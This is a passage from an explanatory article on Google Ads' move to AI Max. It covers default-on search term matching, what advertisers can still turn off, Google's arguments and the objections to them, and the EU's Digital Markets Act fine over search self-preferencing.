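Suppose the mortgage lender from an earlier example uses only exact match keywords because it doesn't want to pay to reach people who are just curious about house prices. It also uses automatically created assets to get more headlines. After the upgrade, search term matching is on by default, so the lender's ads can appear on searches it deliberately left out, even though it had only agreed to let Google write some of its text.

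The change is smaller for campaigns that use campaign-level broad match, because they already reached related searches. But they also gain matches without keywords, and their keywords lose their special priority.

Google planned to notify advertisers in their accounts before the change and advised them to switch early "to maintain full control over your campaign setup". Advertisers who wanted to keep the old features could choose only when to switch.

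### What advertisers can still turn off

An upgraded advertiser can turn off individual AI Max features or the whole set. It can't always get its old set-up back.

| Advertiser | How it can refuse | What it loses or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search campaign with none of the older features | Leave AI Max off | It can't add new brand inclusion lists |
| Former user of automatically created assets | Turn off search term matching | It has to check every ad group |
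| Former user of campaign-level broad match | Turn off AI Max | It has to set keywords to broad match individually |
| User of Dynamic Search Ads, from February 2027 | Turn off AI Max after the upgrade | It needs keywords or Performance Max to replace the lost reach |
| Retailer with a standard Shopping campaign | Leave AI Max off | It keeps its current campaign |
| Hotel that wants booking links in a Search campaign | No known way, according to Magpie | It would have to give up those ads |

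AI Max is therefore optional for the clothing shop's Shopping campaign and for many ordinary Search campaigns. A hotel has the least choice because Google is also closing its old campaign type.

Turning off AI Max also disables brand exclusions, so a shop that relies on them would be safer leaving AI Max on and turning off search term matching in every ad group, along with text customization and final URL expansion. It should then check its search terms report for a few weeks to make sure the exclusions still work.

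The default matters most for advertisers who rarely open their accounts. A large retailer has staff to read Google's notices and reverse a setting within a day, but the owner of a small guesthouse may not notice the change until the next bill, or may never connect a higher bill with the new setting.

### Google's reasons and the objections

Google's main argument for merging the older features is that Dynamic Search Ads rely too heavily on an advertiser's web pages. Ervin says searches have become more complex and unpredictable, so Google needs to combine those pages with the advertiser's ads and "real-time intent signals" (what a person wants at that moment). He also points to the extra controls in AI Max, and the post describes the upgrade as a move "from manual maintenance to scalable, AI-powered growth".

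There is a good practical case for this. An advertiser using Dynamic Search Ads, broad match and automatically created assets has three overlapping tools and may struggle to work out which of them found a customer. Google would also have fewer systems to maintain.

But this is an argument for offering AI Max, not for turning on search term matching by default for advertisers who only wanted extra headlines. Google could have moved those campaigns with only text customization on and invited advertisers to add the other two features. Ervin cites an average gain of 7% from using all three, but an average doesn't show whether a particular company would gain.

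Media buyers have also complained about how Google chooses ads for its AI answers. Digiday's *As industry anticipates AI search ads, buyers scrutinize Google's AI Max* reports that they couldn't buy those placements directly, and that Google selected ads from AI Max campaigns "a little like a prize bingo game". Digiday called AI Max the only way into AI Overviews and AI Mode, but broad match and Performance Max also qualify, according to Google's documentation. An advertiser who believes Digiday's claim may turn on AI Max only out of fear of disappearing from Google's AI search.

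The most serious objection is that Google decides which searches are relevant and also earns money when people click. Google can answer that it needs advertisers to succeed, since companies that lose money on ads eventually spend less. This does restrain Google, especially with large advertisers that run good experiments.

This restraint is weaker when advertisers can't see the loss. An advertiser with too few sales for a reliable test may keep paying for AI Max because its average ROAS still looks healthy, whether or not Google intends this.

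### What European competition law covers

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets special rules for very large technology companies. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million under this law for favouring its own services in search results, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). A separate fine of €430 million concerned its app store.

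The search decision matters to retailers and hotels because it covers Google's comparison-shopping and lodging services. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission finds that Google ranks these services, along with its flight and train services and several others, more favourably than other companies' similar services. For example, a rival hotel-booking site could appear below Google's hotel listings even if it is just as useful to the traveller.

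The violation concerns how Google Search ranks services in its results. The Commission did not rule on how AI Max matches ads to searches, what advertisers pay per click or whether Google may turn on AI Max automatically, so a retailer can't use this decision to demand its old settings back. Google's online advertising services are also regulated under the Act, so other obligations may apply to them.

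The decision could still affect advertisers indirectly. If Google has to make its hotel listings less prominent in Europe, fewer people may see the ads inside them, and more may reach hotels through other booking sites. A hotel could then get fewer clicks from Google even if it changed nothing.

The Commission gave Google 60 days, until about 21 September, to end the practice. Rijo reports that Google appealed both fines in October. The search fine, about $525 million, is less than Google earned from Search advertising in an average day of the third quarter. Continued violations could cost much more, because the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. At the third quarter's revenue, 5% would be about $69 million a day, but the actual limit would be somewhat lower because the previous year's revenue was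 lower.

Any change to the hotel listings could come as Google moves Hotel campaigns to Search campaigns for Travel. If the hotel group in Lisbon and Porto gets fewer bookings from its hotel ads this winter, it should compare bookings from people searching in Europe with those from people searching in the United States or Brazil. A fall only in Europe would suggest that the cause is the new layout or weaker European demand. If bookings fell everywhere, that would be a reason to check the bids and settings that Google transferred.
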